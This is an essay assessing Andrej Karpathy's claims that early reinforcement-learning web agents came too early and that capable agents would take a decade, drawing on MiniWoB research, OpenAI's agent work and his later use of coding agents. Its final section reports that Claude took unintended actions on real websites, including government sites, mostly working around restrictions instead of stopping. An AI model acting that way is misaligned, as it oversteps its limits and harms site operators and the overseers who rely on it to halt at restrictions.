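Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 that the Atari agents, Universe and his own web agents came too early to work. He also predicted that agents fit to do an employee's job would take about a decade. The first claim could be right even if the prediction is wrong, and the evidence for each is different.

### The diagnosis and the forecast

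Karpathy called the turn to reinforcement learning on games "a misstep" that the early OpenAI shared. He judged his own project just as harshly, although it used web pages instead of games. He said an agent that presses keys and clicks at random finds a reward so rarely that "you just won't learn", however much computing power it uses. He said the networks lacked the "power of representation", meaning what a network has already learned about its inputs and can reuse, such as that a certain shape is a button. Today's computer-use agents, which operate ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, get their representations from a large language model before they start to practise.

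Karpathy predicted "the decade of agents" in response to people who had called 2025 the year of AI agents, among them Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia (Fortune, 2025). His test was whether an employer would give a piece of work to an agent instead of an employee or an intern, and in October 2025 he thought they wouldn't. He said agents weren't intelligent enough, handled images and sound poorly, couldn't use a computer properly, and didn't remember what people told them (he called the ability to do this continual learning). He judged these problems hard but soluble. He based the ten years on some 15 years of watching AI predictions succeed and fail, not on a trend or a model, and said "it just feels like a decade to me".

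He had made both claims before. In January 2025, when OpenAI released Operator, an agent that worked in a web browser, Karpathy posted that Universe and World of Bits had come too early, because language models had to come first. He also called 2025 to 2035 the decade of agents.

An older talk contains the same two ideas. The Chinese business site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) presented it as his latest thinking in *Karpathy最新Agent观点*, but it seems to date from about 2023. In it he describes agents as newly back in fashion and expects people building them will probably need no reinforcement learning (RL), which was no longer true by 2025. He says that RL was the only tool his team had in 2016, and that they should have forgotten about agents and built language models. He bases the ten-year estimate on self-driving cars, because a drive around the block is easy to demonstrate but turning it into a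 product takes a decade.

If that dating is right, the forecast has slipped by two years, from 2033 (ten years after 2023) to 2035 (ten years after the Patel interview). Karpathy was probably applying a rule of thumb about hard products, which is weak evidence of how much work remains.

### MiniWoB without a language model

Researchers kept using MiniWoB, the set of small test pages from World of Bits, so later results on it offer a rough test of Karpathy's diagnosis. If he is right, agents without pretraining should have stayed near the 2017 level, about a third of the human success rate.

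Some of them did far better within a year. Liu and colleagues used demonstrations only to outline the steps of a task. Their agent reached 99% on a mock email inbox, compared with 43% for the same network trained by cloning and then RL. On a mock social-media page, the figures were 100% and 15%. They also rebuilt the Alaska Airlines form from the 2017 experiments and estimated that a random agent had less than a one in $10^{20}$ chance of earning any reward on it. Their agent earned an average reward of 0.97 out of 1 with a single demonstration, while the 2017 agent had earned 0.57 with about 80 demonstrations.

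At Google, Gur, Rueckert and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Navigate the Web*, showed that an agent could manage without human demonstrations altogether. Their agent, QWeb, succeeded every time on several of the difficult pages. Part of the solution was to make the reward less sparse. Let $\Phi(s)$ be the share of elements on the page that already match the correctly completed page. After each action the agent receives an extra reward of

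$$\gamma\,\bigl(\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr),$$

where $\gamma$ is a constant. On a booking form with an origin, a destination and a date, entering the right date raises $\Phi$ by a third, so the agent gets credit at once. Suppose a random agent fills each field correctly once in 100 tries. It completes the whole form once in a million attempts, but it earns the reward for a given field once in 100, and it can learn the fields one at a time.

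Gur and colleagues also found a way to generate demonstrations. They let a program act on a page without any instruction, then used a second network to infer an instruction that matched the result. If the program happened to enter London as the destination, its actions could serve as a demonstration of "fly to London". This gave them as many solved examples as they wanted.

So Karpathy's "you just won't learn" is too strong. But each of these successes relied on knowledge supplied by the designers. To give the extra reward, they had to specify the completed page in advance, which is possible for a synthetic form but not for an unfamiliar website. QWeb, like the 2017 agents, received instructions already split into fields and relied partly on matching words between the instruction and the page. Liu and colleagues collected separate demonstrations for every task, so an agent trained on one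 page was of little use on the next.

One of their results even supports the diagnosis. Their agent reached 94% on a task that required selecting checkboxes labelled with synonyms of the words in the instruction. It probably benefited from pretrained word embeddings, which Gur and colleagues mention as part of the earlier method. An embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, learned from a large body of text, so that words with similar meanings get similar numbers. These embeddings were a small-scale form of pretraining and supplied some of the knowledge of English that the 2017 agents lacked.

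*A data-driven approach for learning to control computers* (2022) is harder to reconcile with what Karpathy said. It combined behavioral cloning with RL, as World of Bits had, and reached the human average across MiniWoB++, an enlarged version of the benchmark. The researchers concluded that earlier attempts had mainly lacked enough human data. Performance kept rising as they added demonstrations, up to 400 times as many as previous studies had used. World of Bits had about 17 hours of demonstrations, and 400 times that would be about 6,800 hours, or more than three years of full-time work for one person. On these pages, then, more demonstrations could make up for much of the missing "representation". But nobody could pay for that much data on every website, and an agent can match the human average while still failing some tasks.

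A year later, *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks* (2023) tested a pretrained language model on the same benchmark. The model beat the best agents trained by supervised learning alone by 37 percentage points and the best trained by RL alone by 27. Only CC-Net, the agent from the 2022 work, scored higher, but on some tasks it chose what to type from a prepared list. Without the list, CC-Net scored 6% below the language model, which had used far less expert data and practice.

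These results support a weaker version of the diagnosis. Early agents could learn small, fixed tasks if someone collected demonstrations or built the needed knowledge into the training. Pretraining made much of that work unnecessary and gave agents knowledge they could use on more than one page.

### World of Bits 2

OpenAI's later work fits this version. The company released ChatGPT agent in 2025, and Casey Chu, who worked on it, said the team's codename for the computer-use part was "World of Bits 2". He traced the project back to about 2017. His colleague Issa Fulford says in The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality* that a model must already manage "a basic completion of tasks" before RL begins.

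The reward was still sparse. The team graded the outcome of a task and left the model to work out which tools to use and when. Unlike in 2017, training started with a pretrained model that already succeeded often enough for RL to reinforce its successes. Karpathy named sparse reward and weak representations as two causes of failure, but better representations largely overcame the problem of sparse reward too.

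The computing power used for training increased too. Chu guessed that the 2025 agent's training used about 100,000 times as much as the 2017 agent's, and OpenAI could train on hundreds of thousands of virtual machines at once. Comparing the two agents therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from pretraining and how much from longer practice, although Fulford's remark suggests that practice alone would have been a poor use of the machines.

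### Learning from experience

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning who co-wrote its standard textbook, rejects the idea that agents need a language model first. Patel, who had interviewed Sutton shortly before, put his argument to Karpathy. Sutton argues that an animal makes sense of the world by acting in it, without labelled examples or language, and that an artificial agent should be able to learn to use a computer screen the same way, starting from nothing. On this view, training a language model on millions of years' worth of text looks like a detour.

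Karpathy replied that animals don't start from nothing. A zebra runs after its mother minutes after birth, too soon to have learned this by trial and error. Evolution built the ability in. Engineers can't rerun evolution, so they train networks to imitate what people have written on the internet. He calls this pretraining "crappy evolution", a rough substitute that prepares a network for RL, and he describes the result as closer to a ghost than to an animal.

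Patel objected that evolution can't have handed down knowledge in that sense. The human genome holds about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every connection in a brain, so animals must inherit mainly a way of learning. Karpathy conceded part of this. He said that pretraining fills a network with facts and, separately, builds general procedures for solving problems. He suspects that the facts hold agents back, because agents do badly when a situation departs from what is common on the internet. He would like to strip out most of the knowledge and keep a "cognitive core".

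That concession weakens the zebra argument in general, but less so for web agents. People build web pages for readers who already know what a departure date is, and inherited skill at learning doesn't supply that knowledge. An agent starting from nothing would have to learn English from booking forms. However, the MiniWoB experiments don't refute Sutton, because their agents practised one small task at a time and had nothing like an animal's long and varied life in which to learn. Karpathy also agrees with Sutton about one gap, since he listed continual learning among the things agents lack.

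### The forecast after a year

Whether the forecast is holding up depends on what "agent" means. The programmer Simon Willison, whose blog collects Karpathy's remarks under *43 posts tagged “andrej-karpathy”*, made this point as soon as the interview came out. He agreed that agents able to replace a person and learn on the job would not arrive in 2025. But he used "agent" to mean a language model that runs tools in a loop until it finishes a task, and he said coding agents of that sort were "here already".

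Karpathy's opinion of coding agents changed within about ten weeks. In October 2025 he described Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, as "net unhelpful" for nanochat, his compact program for training a chatbot. They kept misreading his code because it departed from the patterns common on the internet. On 26 December he posted that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer, according to 凤凰网's *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026), a Chinese commentary on his change of mind. Futurum Group's *Karpathy’s Thread Signals AI-Driven Development Breakpoint* quotes his sense that he could be "10X more powerful" if he learned to combine the new tools, which he still called "fallible". By February he had written, in a post that Willison reproduces, that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

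In March 2026, Karpathy told the No Priors podcast that he had probably not typed a line of code since December. Ma (2026), in *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn't written a line of code in months*, reports that he had gone from writing 80% of his code himself to delegating 80% of it. These are one programmer's impressions, and Willison's October verdict suggests the change was less sudden for others.

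The work he gave the agents provides firmer evidence. By March, in a system he called autoresearch, a coding agent was running hundreds of experiments on nanochat, the program whose development agents had hindered in October. In Versolexis' transcript of the podcast, he says that an overnight run found better settings for a model he had already tuned by hand, with two decades of experience. Tuning is easier to delegate than writing unusual code, because each change can be judged by a single number. Karpathy himself said that this kind of automation doesn't work where nobody can measure success. He also complained that using an agent felt like talking to a brilliant PhD student and a 10-year-old at once.

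In November 2025 Karpathy wrote that AI can practise a task if its environment can be reset, allows many attempts, and rewards each attempt automatically. Software with good tests meets all three conditions, which by his account is why programming came first. Websites don't, so World of Bits tried to meet the conditions with recorded pages and prepared answers. Universe allowed too few attempts because its environments could run only in real time.

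Karpathy joined Anthropic in May 2026 and works on pretraining there. According to Axios, he was to start a team that uses Claude to speed up that research. When he said of Claude Fable 5 in June that "working software increasingly comes out on a tap", he was praising his employer's product, and he had said in March that people inside the big laboratories feel pressure over what they can say. But he had changed his mind about coding agents months before he took the job, so his statements from before he joined are better evidence.

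InternetUA's *Лише п’ять тисяч людей у світі знають справжню силу ШІ* (2026) reports an October 2026 post in which Karpathy made a rough guess that 20 million people use the best models for professional work and have seen agents complete complex projects from a single request. He guessed that perhaps 5,000 people have access to the laboratories' strongest internal systems, in which thousands of agents can work together for weeks on large software projects. He also recalled that he had been typing code by hand less than a year earlier.

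For programming, then, what Karpathy expected to take a decade took months, at least for work that someone can check. His forecast about agents working as employees is harder to judge. In March he still described continual learning as an undeveloped science, and he had not given his home agent access to his email or calendar, mainly because of security and privacy. He doesn't seem to have named a new date. Ten years now looks too long for most work done at a computer, but an agent that learns a job over months, as an intern does, would need at least continual learning, which he then considered unsolved.

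His praise also concerns computer use only indirectly, because coding agents work mostly with text and commands. The agent that runs his house found the loudspeakers by scanning the home network, looked up how to control them, and sent them instructions directly. Karpathy concluded that many apps shouldn't exist and that devices should offer agents an API, an interface meant for programs. If companies follow that advice, agents will do much of their work without the screen, mouse and keyboard that OpenAI designed Universe around.

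### Agents on live websites

Many websites will go on serving people, and agents that use them can do real damage. In 2017 the World of Bits team replayed recorded airline sites so that a clumsy agent couldn't buy a ticket by accident. Anthropic had a different problem with capable agents. In October 2026 it reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Karpathy's list of what agents lacked in 2025 covered abilities such as memory and computer use. An employer would also want to know that an agent stops when it meets a restriction, and greater ability doesn't guarantee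 that.
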